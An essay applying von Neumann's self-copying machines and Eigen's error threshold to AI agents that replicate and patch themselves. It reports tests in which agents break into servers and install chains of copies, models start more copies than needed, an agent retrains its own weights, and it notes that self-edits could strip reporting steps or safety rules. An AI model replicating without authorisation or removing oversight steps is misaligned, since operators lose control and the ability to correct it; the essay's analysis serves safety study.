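# Error thresholds and self-repair in living systems as models for AI agents that copy and patch themselves

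## What an AI agent passes on when it copies itself

Living things make mistakes when they copy their genes, yet some lines of descent have lasted for billions of years. Since the late 1940s, mathematicians and biologists have developed theories about when a line of self-copying things keeps or loses its information, and what repair can do about the losses. They had molecules, cells and imaginary machines in mind, but AI agents now pose the same problem in software. An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results, and repeats this until the task ends. Some agents can already install a working copy of themselves on another computer, and some can edit their own code.

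Suppose an agent that can edit its own code starts a copy of itself. The copy edits its code and starts another, and so on for a hundred copies. The last one might barely run, it might be the same as the first agent for all practical purposes, or it might work better because the copies that worked badly left no copies of their own. The outcome depends on how accurately the agents copy, how well they repair errors, and which of them last long enough to copy themselves. Any one of these can fail while the other two work, so it helps to consider copying, repair and selection separately.

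### The parts of an agent

"The agent" is really a bundle of things that happen to sit on one machine, and a copy gets them in different ways.

| Part | What it is | Where a copy gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a language model learned in training, which fix how it responds | From the parent's disk, or from a public download site |
| Inference runtime | The program that computes the model's answers from the weights | Often from a fresh installation |
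| Harness | The program that links the model to tools such as a command line | From the parent |
| Prompt and settings | Standing instructions and options | From the parent |
| Memory | Notes, logs and other files the agent has saved | From the parent, if the copying procedure includes them |
| Keys and passwords | Text that opens accounts and machines | From the parent, but they work only while the issuer accepts them |
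| Computer, power, network | What the agent runs on | The copy needs its own each time |

Researchers differ on what an agent copies when it replicates itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, define self-replication as copying the weights, the application code and the runtime environment. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, count the weights, runtime, harness and prompt. Neither list includes memory. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper about agents that no single party controls, describes each running instance as passing on keys, policies and memory, and treats the machine it runs on as disposable.

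Memory matters more than its place in these lists suggests. Animals mostly do not pass on to their offspring the changes their bodies undergo during life, but an agent has no such barrier. If it writes a wrong conclusion in its notes and later copies them, the copy starts out with that conclusion.

A copy can also get its weights from somewhere other than its parent. In most of the successful runs that Air and colleagues describe, the agent copied the weights straight from its own machine. In a few, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, though nobody had suggested this. A copy made that way has the right weights, but it would not inherit any damage or improvement to its parent's weights. This is close to restoration, which is repair that uses a stored reference to bring back a known earlier state, except that no one intended a repair.

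An agent that uses a company's model over the internet cannot copy the model's weights, because it has no access to them. When Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of February 2026, it instead installed the weights of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. The resulting agent worked, but for the purposes of inheritance it was not a copy of Opus, because it ran on Qwen's weights.

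Playtech's Romanian article *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* points out that a copy also needs a machine with processors, memory and electricity, and that server companies require accounts, payments and checks before they provide these. Stealing a machine avoids the payment, but the copy still has to find one to steal.

*Inherited information* is whatever a copy receives from its parent: weights, code, stored memory and settings. A *lineage* is an agent, its copies, their copies and so on. *Copying fidelity* is the probability that a copy is identical to its parent. By this strict standard, a copy with one altered character in a settings file is not identical, even though most such changes would not affect the agent's behavior.

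### Evolutionary terms, with agents in them

One reason to borrow biologists' terms is given in *A Biologist’s Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, where alexwasburne, who trained in theoretical biology, argues that the mathematics of competition is the same for species, firms and investment funds. It is much less clear whether the rest of the biology carries over, and the definitions already show a few places where it may not.

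A *generation* is one step of copying from parent to copy, so counting generations measures depth rather than the number of agents. If one agent starts ten copies, all ten belong to the first generation. If each copy starts the next, the tenth copy belongs to the tenth generation, and there have been ten chances to introduce a mistake.

*Inheritance* is the passing of information from parent to copy. If an agent stores a rule such as "never delete files without a backup" in its settings and copies those settings, its copy inherits the rule. A *mutation* is any change in the inherited information between one generation and the next, whether accidental, such as a file cut short in transfer, or deliberate, such as a line of code that the agent rewrote.

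A mutation is a *fault* with respect to a particular function if it makes an agent worse at that function. For example, deleting the step in which an agent reports to its operator is a serious fault for oversight but not for copying, which it may even speed up.

A *patch* is a change that an agent makes to its own inherited information, intending to repair or improve it. A patch can change the agent's weights. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a test in which the security company Irregular asked an agent to fix an application that gave wrong answers. The agent retrained the model behind the application and replaced it with the new version. Because the agent ran on the same model, it had also replaced its own weights. An agent makes a patch because it expects the change to help, though it may be wrong. Genetic mutations arise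 without regard to whether they will help, so genes have no close equivalent of a patch.

*Fitness* is how fast a given type of agent multiplies in a given environment. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, put it in a form that is easy to work with. In the simplest version of their model the agents do not collaborate. Let *q* be the probability that one agent's attempt to add agents succeeds, *κ* the average number it adds when it does, and *μ* the fraction of existing agents lost over the same interval. The population then grows at the rate

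*κq − μ*

per interval, and it shrinks if *q* is below *μ/κ*. An agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts, adds two agents each time and faces a 20% risk of loss has a fitness of 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2.

*Selection* is the change in a population that comes from inherited differences in fitness. If a second type of agent has a fault in its installation routine and succeeds in only 15% of attempts, its fitness is 0.1. Both types grow, but if they start in equal numbers, the sound agents outnumber the faulty ones by about seven to one after twenty intervals. The faulty type disappears only if something else, such as a shortage of machines, limits the total number of agents.

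Crawley and Tanaka's own model has no selection because they hold the mix of agent types fixed while the number of agents changes. They also count an agent as an addition whether or not it is an exact copy of an existing one. Their equation therefore describes whether a population grows, but not whether the agents in it are getting worse, which could happen even in a lineage that spreads quickly.

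*Drift* is change by chance. Suppose four agents run on separate machines, and only one still has a sound version of some routine. If an administrator switches off two of the machines without checking what runs on them, there is a one in two chance that the sound version is lost, regardless of its quality. With four thousand agents, a thousand of them sound, switching off half at random would barely change the proportion of sound ones.

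### Three sources of decline

If the hundredth agent does turn out worse than the first, the cause may be faulty copying. A transfer may have broken off early, or the copying script may have left out a folder of notes. Ordinary file checks make wrong bits very rare, but a script can omit the same folder every time, and checks on the files it did copy won't detect the omission.

Errors in patching can build up even when every copy is exact. For example, an agent might change how it retries failed commands in a way that helps with its current task but breaks something it did not think to test. When it then copies itself exactly, the copy has the same fault.

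An agent's fitness can also drop because its environment changes, even if every byte is the same as in the first agent. A server company may change its login procedure, a key may expire, or administrators may close the security hole the lineage had been using to spread.

If someone kept the first agent's files, an investigator can tell these cases apart fairly directly by running the first agent on the hundredth agent's machine and giving it the same work. Microbiologists do much the same thing when they thaw a frozen ancestor and let it compete with its descendants. If the first agent does just as badly as the hundredth, the environment is the cause. If it does better, the inherited information has got worse. Comparing each generation's files with its parent's, and checking the differences against a log of deliberate edits, would then show whether copying or patching caused the decline.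 In practice more than one cause may be at work, and an agent that edits its own logs would make the test much harder.

Reducing one source of decline can also worsen another. An agent that never edits itself cannot make a bad patch, but it also cannot adapt to a changing environment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* treats copying and self-editing as separate levels of ability. At the lower level, an agent does not edit itself and persists by starting new instances faster than anyone takes them down. At the higher level, it also proposes changes to its own code, tests them, deploys them and watches for anything that gets worse.

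A lineage of agents could develop in three ways. It could decay, with faults arriving faster than anything removes them, so that later generations work less and less well. It could stay the same, if copying is so exact, and patching so rare or so careful, that the hundredth agent is effectively identical to the first. Or faults could keep arising, but the agents that carry them leave fewer copies, so selection removes the faults about as fast as they arise. The outcome could also differ between functions of the same agent. For example, the ability to make copies might hold steady while the ability to follow instructions decays.

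### What replication tests have measured

Apart from experiments in which researchers themselves breed language models, the evidence on self-copying agents comes from safety tests of whether an agent can copy itself, or whether it will do so without being asked. Hardly any of the results address what happens after many rounds of copying.

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI needs to replicate itself. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. The tests covered each skill separately, not a complete act of copying, so there was no second generation to examine.

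Zhang and colleagues tested how willing models are to copy themselves. They gave 21 models the job of keeping an online service running and found that more than half tended to start more copies of themselves than the job required. The models differed widely. In one of the two settings, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial, but the Qwen model made more copies than necessary every time and the Claude model never did. The study measures how many copies an agent starts, but not how many generations of copies follow.

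Air and colleagues come closest to showing a lineage. In their longest chain, an agent broke into a server and installed a copy of itself, that copy did the same on a second server, and the second copy did the same on a third. The three copyings took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the test. At that pace, a hundred generations would take a little under four days, so the time required doesn't make the thought experiment about the hundredth agent far-fetched.

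In a separate series of runs with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Each step gave the agent a different kind of security hole, and the later ones may have been harder, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the agent decayed from copy to copy. The success rate is the share of attempts that ended in a copy able to answer requests, which does not measure how faithful the copies were. A failed attempt leaves no copy and so passes on no fault, and a copy that answers requests may still differ from its parent in many ways.

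The newest results concern cheap hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when carrying them out in sequence. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in a closed network in four out of five trials. The devices required no password, so this success rate is an upper bound. Eight devices allow at most eight successive copyings, even if each device passes the agent on to exactly one other.

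As of December 2026, there seems to be no documented case outside tests of an AI lineage that ran through several generations. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but still classes full escape as hypothetical. In a claim from autumn 2026, reported in OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, a developer told an agent that its owner had died, and the agent opened a cryptocurrency wallet and sent some 40 sub-agents out to earn money. The story rests on the developer's word, and nothing in it suggests that the sub-agents started copies of their own.

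The main obstacle to an agent copying itself appears to be lasting access to servers and the money to pay for them, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. A parent agent cannot pass these on to its copy. The article also cites Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks unauthorised copying may be more likely in a place already set up to run powerful models. In an AI company's own data centre, for example, the servers and software would already be in place.

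## Von Neumann on self-copying machines and unreliable parts

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann, who was also working on some of the first electronic computers, began a theory of automata meant to cover both machines and living things. He worked mainly on how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself, and how a large machine could work properly even though its parts sometimes fail. He found an answer to each problem but never combined the two answers. An AI agent that copies itself faces both problems.

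Von Neumann published an outline of the self-copying machine in 1951, but most of his work on it appeared only after his death. Arthur Burks assembled *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) from von Neumann's unfinished manuscript and a bad typescript of his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, so some of the wording is Burks's.

### A description used twice

Von Neumann started from a contradiction between living things and machines. Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over evolutionary time more complicated ones. But a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and apparently has to be, because it needs a full plan of the product as well as the means to carry it out, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

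To study this, he imagined a machine floating in a large container with an unlimited supply of simple parts. These come in about a dozen kinds, such as girders, switches, muscles that contract, and devices that weld or cut. The machine has three components. The *constructor* reads a description of any machine, coded on a chain of parts that works like punched tape, and builds that machine from the parts around it. (According to *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, von Neumann got a hint for the constructor from Alan Turing's universal computer, which can carry out any computation if given a suitable description.) The *copier* turns any description into two copies. The *controller* switches the other two on in the right order and can tie things together or cut them loose.

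A, B and C denote these components, and φ(X) denotes the description of a machine X. Self-copying starts with the machine A + B + C, with φ(A + B + C) attached to it.

1. The controller starts the copier, which turns the one description into two.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads one of the descriptions, uses it up, and builds a second A + B + C.
3. The controller ties the remaining description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

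The offspring is now exactly what the parent was at the start. But the parent has passed on its only description and can't reproduce again, so the lineage continues but doesn't grow. Burks notes that if the copier makes three copies in step 1, parent and offspring both end up complete.

The constructor reads the description as instructions, while the copier duplicates it symbol by symbol without interpreting it. This avoids an infinite regress. If the constructor had to build the offspring's description too, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) explains the same difficulty with a factory whose instructions need further instructions for copying them. Von Neumann later laid out a version of his machine on a grid of cells, in which the plan of a machine takes up more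 than twice as many cells as the machine itself, so the machine cannot hold its own plan inside its body.

In von Neumann's solution, φ(A + B + C) describes only the machine, and the copier duplicates that description. The copier has a fixed size but can copy a tape of any length, so nothing has to contain itself. The definition isn't circular either, because he specified the three components for an arbitrary machine X before choosing A + B + C as X.

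Von Neumann gave two reasons for having the copier read a description instead of scanning the machine itself. The practical one, from the lectures, is that a tape is a line, whereas a machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of what has already been copied. He gave a deeper reason in the manuscript. To find out what state a part is in, the copier has to stimulate it and see how it reacts, and stimulating a working machine may change it. The description doesn't change while the copier inspects it. Copying a database file while a program is writing to it raises a similar problem.

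*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains that a machine needs both a constructor and a copier to keep reproducing. A constructor with its own description can build a copy of itself, but that copy has no description, so it cannot build another. A copier alone only produces more descriptions.

### Which changes the offspring inherit

Suppose the machine and its description also include a device D that has nothing to do with reproduction. A random change to the part of the description that specifies D will give the offspring an altered device, D′, which it will pass on to its own offspring. A change to the part that specifies A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile.

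Damage to the machine itself has different effects. If it hits A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce completely. If it hits D, the parent does its other work badly, but the offspring gets a sound D because the constructor builds it from the description rather than from the parent's D.

An exception that matters for agents is that a damaged copier might keep running but write wrong symbols into the description. All the machine's descendants would then inherit those errors. Von Neumann mentions only briefly that such damage can misdirect reproduction.

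Von Neumann also saw no difficulty in adding devices that would edit a machine's description according to its experience, so that experience would alter heredity. He called this a step in the right direction that would need a great deal of further analysis. Such edits are close to what an agent does when it patches itself.

### The critical size

Since a machine can copy itself, the argument about machine tools can't hold for all machines. Von Neumann concluded that it holds only below a certain level of "complication", by which he meant the difficulty of what a machine can do rather than the intricacy of its structure. Machines below that level can only build machines less complicated than themselves, while a machine above it can build others that are as complicated or more so, if it has the right arrangement of parts.

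Von Neumann admitted that the concept was vague and, having no exact measure, used the number of parts as a crude substitute. With one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, he guessed that the minimum was "in the millions", but said he had no good estimate. The number also depends on what one counts as a part. He warned that if the parts are as capable as whole organisms, the problem disappears, because the parts already do what one wanted to explain.

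Systems below the critical size can still copy themselves. Crystals grow more of themselves, and Christopher Langton showed that a pattern on a grid can reproduce without being able to build anything else (recounted in Pesavento, 1995). According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann knew that simpler designs could replicate, and was looking for the minimum that would let machines evolve through inherited variation. This fits the book, where he suggests making inheritable mutation part of the definition of self-reproduction to exclude crystals.

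A lineage well above the critical size could therefore still decay. Exceeding that size means that a machine *can* have offspring as good as itself. How often it does depends on how often the copier makes mistakes and what happens to the defective offspring, and the scheme includes no error rate.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann did calculate error rates, but for machines that compute. In his Illinois lectures, he worked out how reliable each part must be if a single failure stops the whole machine. For a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, to run seven hours between failures, the tubes could fail only about once in 10¹³ operations. Real tubes failed more often than that. If a single neuron's failure could likewise stop a human brain, neurons could fail only once in 2 × 10²⁰ firings for the brain to last sixty years.

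Von Neumann concluded that organisms must work in spite of errors. As he described it, an organism detects whether an error matters, works around the damaged region if it does, and repairs the region later if it can. Engineers designed computers to stop at the first error because a fault is much easier to find when it is the only one.

Another set of lectures, given in January 1952 and printed in 1956, treats the problem mathematically. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, begins with a memory element that keeps one bit by sending it round a loop. Let *ε* be the chance that the element gets the bit wrong on each cycle, and *ρₛ* the probability that the bit is correct after *s* cycles. Then

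*ρₛ₊₁ = (1 − ε)ρₛ + ε(1 − ρₛ)*

and therefore

*ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ(ρ₀ − ½).*

If *ε* is 1% and the bit starts out correct, the chance that it is still correct after a hundred cycles is 56.6%, hardly better than a coin toss. The chance would be the same for a bit copied through a hundred generations at that error rate. Gács (1986) points out that information decays wherever a computer keeps it, so something has to maintain it actively.

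Von Neumann's remedy was to have three machines do the same work and to pass on the answer that at least two of them give. A component that he called a majority organ does the voting. If each input is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability *3η² − 2η³*. The majority organ also makes mistakes, with probability *ε*, so the probability of a wrong output is

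*η\* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).*

Suppose each machine is wrong 10% of the time and the majority organ 1% of the time. At least two of the three inputs are wrong in 3 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.001 = 2.8% of cases, and the output is wrong in 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.028 = 3.7% of cases. If three such outputs go into another majority organ, the error falls to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it down to about 1.03%. The error cannot fall below 1%, because the last majority organ is itself wrong 1% of the time.

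If the majority organ is instead wrong 20% of the time, the same machines give a wrong output in 21.7% of cases, so the vote has made things worse. A second round raises the error to 27%. The threshold is an *ε* of one sixth. At or above it, repeated voting pushes the error towards 50%, where the output carries no information, however good the inputs were.

Even that limit assumes the best case, in which all three inputs ought to agree. To prove that voting can protect any circuit, von Neumann needed *ε* to be below 0.73%, though he said this figure had no absolute significance. His construction roughly triples the number of components for each additional step in the longest chain of operations. A circuit ten steps deep would need about 59,000 components, and he called the procedure impractical.

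To get below the error rate of a single component, von Neumann replaced every wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. If nearly all the wires in a bundle are on, the bundle means "yes", and if hardly any are on, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Errors still build up as bundles pass through a circuit. With bundles of five wires, two bundles that each have four wires on can combine with an empty one to give a bundle with only three on, which means neither yes nor no. He therefore added a "restoring organ", which shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among groups of three. If 78.8% of the wires are on going in, about 88.4% are on coming out. With large enough bundles and good enough components, the chance of a malfunction can be as small as one likes.

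The restoring organ moves each bundle of wires towards the value that most of them already carry. It has no stored reference, so it does not restore a known earlier state. If 60% of the wires carry the wrong value, it will spread that value to more of them.

The neurologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with these findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. For AI agents, the assumption that errors are independent is probably the bigger difficulty. Three agents with the same parent may all have inherited the same wrong note, in which case they will all vote for the same wrong answer. If 8 of the 10 percentage points of error in the example came from faults that all three share, voting among them could not bring the error below 8%.

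### Two schemes that do not meet

The self-copying machine has no means of repair. Its copier duplicates a damaged description as readily as a sound one, and its constructor builds whatever the description specifies. The voting machine does not copy itself or repair anything. It masks faults by producing the right output even when some components are wrong, but those components remain as unreliable as before.

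One could combine self-copying with error correction by giving each machine three copies of its description and taking a majority vote on every symbol before building. If each copy had independent errors in 1% of its symbols and the voting made no errors, about 0.03% of symbols would come out wrong. Burks lists a "probabilistic model" among five kinds of self-reproducing machine that von Neumann considered, but von Neumann worked out only the grid version at length and didn't finish it.

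### The scheme applied to an agent

An AI agent has something corresponding to each component.

| Von Neumann's machine | AI agent | Does the copy inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Files on disk: weights, code, settings, memory | Yes, if the copying procedure includes them |
| Built machine | The running program | No, the copy starts its own |
| Constructor | Operating system and inference runtime, which turn files into a running program | Often not, because the new computer supplies them |
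| Copier | File-transfer commands | Usually not, because they come with the operating system |
| Controller | The model and harness, which decide what to copy and when | Yes |

The replication tests by Air and colleagues follow this pattern fairly closely. The agent transferred the weights to a new server as a file, without interpreting them, and the software on that server then read the file to run the model. The command that starts the new agent corresponds to the starting signal that a parent on von Neumann's grid sends its offspring after building it in an inactive state.

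Software matches von Neumann's scheme only loosely in several places. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) calls the mapping between his machine and living things "rather loose" too, but software departs from the scheme in different ways.

An agent copies itself using enormous "parts", such as an operating system, a copy command and perhaps a public site for downloading models. Von Neumann thought the problem of self-copying disappeared in such surroundings, so the critical size is of little use for understanding agents. Even a short script can copy itself there, and an agent's ability to do the same is no evidence that its descendants will keep their abilities.

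The controllers also differ greatly, since von Neumann's is a simple switch that does the same thing every time, while an agent's is a language model that selects which commands to run and may include a folder on one occasion but omit it on the next. The model's weights are part of the description, so a fault in them could spoil the copying even if every file transfers perfectly, and the copy would inherit the fault.

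Finally, machine and description are not fully separate in an AI agent. If a running agent's working memory becomes corrupted, the damage disappears when the program stops, as damage to D does in von Neumann's scheme. But a mistake the agent saves in its notes or code becomes part of the description.

### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

A machine can copy its own description without understanding it, but presumably has to understand it to patch itself well. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that self-improving AI has its own version of the critical size, called the introspection threshold. Below it, a system's changes to itself stall or make it worse, while a system above it can keep improving. To be above the threshold, a system must be able to obtain a sufficiently complete description of itself, simulate its own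 operation, and use the results to decide what to change.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For every computable procedure *f* that turns programs into programs, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f(e)* does. Informally, one can always write a program as if it had access to its own source code. The simplest example is a program that prints its own source. It stores text and uses it twice, as a template and as the material that fills the template, much as von Neumann's machine uses its description. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang choose an *f* that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a modified program. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that there is a program that does all this to itself.

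They prove that a program of this kind can turn into any other program by modifying itself a finite number of times. Conversely, they prove that a finite program that can make any edit to itself must contain a description of itself and something that interprets the description. This holds only if nobody supplies the program with its own source code and it computes every edit itself. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every program the system might turn into, whether it would be an improvement.

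The paper presents the threshold as a conjecture, which these results do not establish. It offers no new data and no way to measure how far a system is from the threshold. The proof shows that a system can edit itself into any other program, including all the bad ones. It has the system accept every change and work through the possibilities in order, so it does not show how a system could improve itself. It does imply that if a safety rule is part of the source code, some series of edits can remove it, so whatever enforces the rule has to be somewhere the program cannot write.

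The converse theorem doesn't cover most agents, because an agent with a command line can read its own code from the disk. The paper doesn't count a system as fully autonomous if it gets its code from its environment. That definition may be reasonable, but a bad patch does the same harm wherever the agent got the code.

The paper's distinction between an agent's harness and its weights is more useful here. A model can read its harness as text, but its weights are far larger than its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An agent can therefore copy its weights perfectly without being able to predict what a change to them would do.

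As evidence, the paper cites studies in which models that revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, or get worse if they have no outside feedback. Even systems that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, depend on external benchmarks. These findings fit a threshold, but they also fit the simpler explanation that these systems are bad at telling good changes from bad ones. A better test would give otherwise identical agents different degrees of access to their own code and weights, keep the external benchmark the same, and see whether the number of useful rounds jumps at some level of access.

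The analogy with von Neumann also has a problem. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang place random, undirected change below the threshold and equate it with his degenerative case. But in his scheme, random changes to the description also happen to machines above the critical size, and give those machines inheritable variation. Organisms became more complicated without simulating themselves, because selection preserved useful changes and removed harmful ones. Introspection may well help an agent write better patches, but a lineage might manage without it if enough agents with bad patches fail to leave copies.

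## Eigen's error threshold

Von Neumann never calculated how accurately a self-copying machine must copy its description for the lineage to last, but the German chemist Manfred Eigen did the calculation for molecules. He wanted to know how molecules that copied themselves badly could have kept any information at the origin of life. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, Eigen (1971) found that, for any given rate of copying errors, selection can preserve a message only up to a certain length. If the message is longer, its best version disappears from the population even though it still multiplies faster than every other version. For a message of fixed length, the *error threshold* is the error rate above which this happens.

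### Deriving the threshold

Take a large population of molecules, each a chain of *L* symbols. In RNA, a relative of DNA that can both store information and speed up chemical reactions, the symbols are four kinds of nucleotide. The best sequence makes *σ* copies in the time each of the others makes one. Copying gets each symbol wrong with probability *u*, independently of the rest, so the probability that a whole copy is exact is

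*Q = (1 − u)ᴸ.*

Let *x* be the best sequence's share of the population. In one round of copying it makes *σx* copies, of which *σQx* are exact, while the other sequences make 1 − *x*. If faulty sequences almost never mutate back into the best one, its new share is

*x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x).*

The share stops changing when *x′* equals *x*, which gives

*x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1).*

This is above zero only if *σQ* is greater than 1. In other words, the best sequence has to leave more than one exact copy of itself for every copy that a rival leaves. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a limit on length:

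*L < ln(σ) / u,* approximately, when *u* is small.

Eigen's own version also lets sequences break down at different rates, but the reasoning is the same.

If 1% of symbols are miscopied and the best sequence multiplies ten times as fast as its rivals, the limit is 2.3/0.01, or about 230 symbols.

| Length *L* | Exact copies *Q* | *σQ* | Best sequence's share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 6.05 | 56% |
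| 100 | 36.6% | 3.66 | 30% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1.34 | 4% |
| 250 | 8.1% | 0.81 | 0% |

At 100 symbols, the best sequence makes up less than a third of the population, and most of the other molecules differ from it by one or two errors. Eigen compared these faulty copies to the tail of a comet. He and Peter Schuster later called the whole set of related sequences a *quasispecies*.

At 250 symbols, the best sequence's share of the population falls from 100% to 8% after one round of copying and 4% after two, and it keeps falling towards zero. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) analyses the same tenfold advantage and finds that, past the threshold, all possible sequences end up almost equally common. No real population could contain them all, since there are about 10¹⁵⁰ RNA sequences 250 symbols long. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the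 flattest* therefore interprets the result as a population that drifts randomly among the possible sequences.

Better copying raises the length limit much more than a bigger advantage does. If the best sequence multiplied a hundred times as fast as its rivals instead of ten times, the limit would only double, to 460 symbols. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would raise it to 2,300. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* points out that the advantage required at a fixed error rate grows exponentially with length. A sequence of 1,000 symbols with 1% errors would have to outgrow its rivals by a factor of about 23,000.

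Eigen thought that evolution would go fastest with copying just accurate enough to keep the best sequence, because a population without errors has nothing new to select from. His threshold calculation assumes an unlimited population. In a small one, the best sequence can disappear by chance even below the threshold. Crosato, Spinney and Morris (2025) found in *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* that when copying is very accurate, one type at a time takes over a finite population almost completely. Chance determines when another type replaces it, so the fittest type isn't reliably the most common.

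### Eigen's paradox

Cells today copy long genomes accurately because they have enzymes that correct copying mistakes. The first self-copying molecules had no enzymes, and with an error rate of around 1% they could have been only about 100 symbols long. Mathis and Smith (2025), in *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs*, note that this is far shorter than the smallest known instructions for an error-correcting enzyme. Eigen's paradox is that accurate copying requires a long genome, which can't itself be maintained without accurate copying.

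Chemists have tried to get round this problem by looking for short RNA molecules that can copy RNA. *RNA World with Inhibitors*, from 2024, describes the accuracy of the molecules made so far as persistently low. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) have since reported a much smaller one, QT45, which is 45 nucleotides long. Copying RNA first produces a complementary strand, which serves as the template for the next copy. QT45 made its own complementary strand with 94.1% of the nucleotides correct. It also made a copy of itself, though from building blocks that the researchers had chosen for the purpose. Each product had a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days.

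At 94.1% accuracy, about 6.5% of complete 45-nucleotide strands would be exact, so by Eigen's formula QT45 would need roughly a fifteenfold advantage over its faulty copies to persist. With a tenfold advantage, the limit would be 38 nucleotides. A full cycle also involves copying twice, which makes the requirement stricter. On these assumptions, QT45's error rate is probably still above the threshold, but by far less than the paradox once suggested. *Brave new RNA world(s)*, a review from April 2026, likewise describes QT45 as a real advance but such systems as far from open-ended evolution.

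The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every error as harmful, when many changes to an RNA molecule leave it working. If half of all errors made no difference, the limit of 230 symbols would double to 460. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) mentions an estimate based on how many changes working RNA molecules tolerate. It suggests that a primitive RNA organism could have had a much longer genome than biologists had assumed, about 7,000 to 8,000 nucleotides at an error rate of 0.1%. That might be enough for simple error correction, but chemists would still have to find an RNA copier that accurate.

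Another proposal divides the information among several short molecules, each below the limit, that help one another multiply. But a molecule can benefit from this help without giving any. According to *Conditions Enabling the Persistence of Cooperating Synthetase, Ligase, and Mutation-Inhibitor Catalytic Polymers*, earlier models show that cooperating molecules can survive such parasites if they stay near their partners, for example inside a droplet or on a mineral surface. Dividing the information doesn't remove the error threshold, though. In a spatial model presented in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, cooperating molecules still die out if the error rate gets too high.

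Mathis and Smith call the paradox unresolved. Proposed solutions work in models, but nobody has yet shown a population of self-copying molecules getting past the threshold in the laboratory. Mathis and Smith suggest that NASA make this one of several well-defined goals for research on the origin of life.

### Losing the best sequence and dying out

A population can lose its best sequence without dying out. The population's survival depends on how many offspring each member leaves, not on how well the best sequence reproduces compared with its rivals, which determines only whether that sequence persists.

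Let *U* be the average number of harmful mutations per genome per generation. If mutations occur independently, a copy has none with probability *e*⁻ᵁ. A mutation-free parent with *R* offspring therefore leaves an average of *Re*⁻ᵁ mutation-free offspring. If that number falls below 1, and the mutated types can't sustain their numbers either, the population goes extinct. With ten offspring per parent, the number falls below 1 when *U* exceeds about 2.3.

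The formula doesn't include how harmful the mutations are. A mildly harmful mutation reduces its carrier's fitness less than a very harmful one, but selection removes it more slowly, so more members of the population carry it. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, notes that in many cases these two effects cancel and average fitness ends up at about *e*⁻ᵁ of the maximum. Harmless mutations don't count towards *U*.

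An example with the same tenfold advantage but different absolute numbers shows how the two thresholds differ. Suppose the best sequence leaves 20 copies per generation, its rivals leave 2, and the sequences are 250 symbols long. Only 8.1% of the copies are exact, so the best sequence leaves 1.6 exact copies. Its numbers grow, but its rivals double every generation, so its share of the population falls toward zero. If food or space limits the total, the best sequence dies out while the rest of the population thrives.

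Now suppose the best sequence leaves 5 copies, its rivals leave half a copy on average, and the length is 200. The error rate is below the threshold, so the best sequence keeps a steady 4% of the population. But it leaves only 0.67 exact copies per generation, and its rivals can't replace themselves either, so the whole population dies out without first losing its best sequence.

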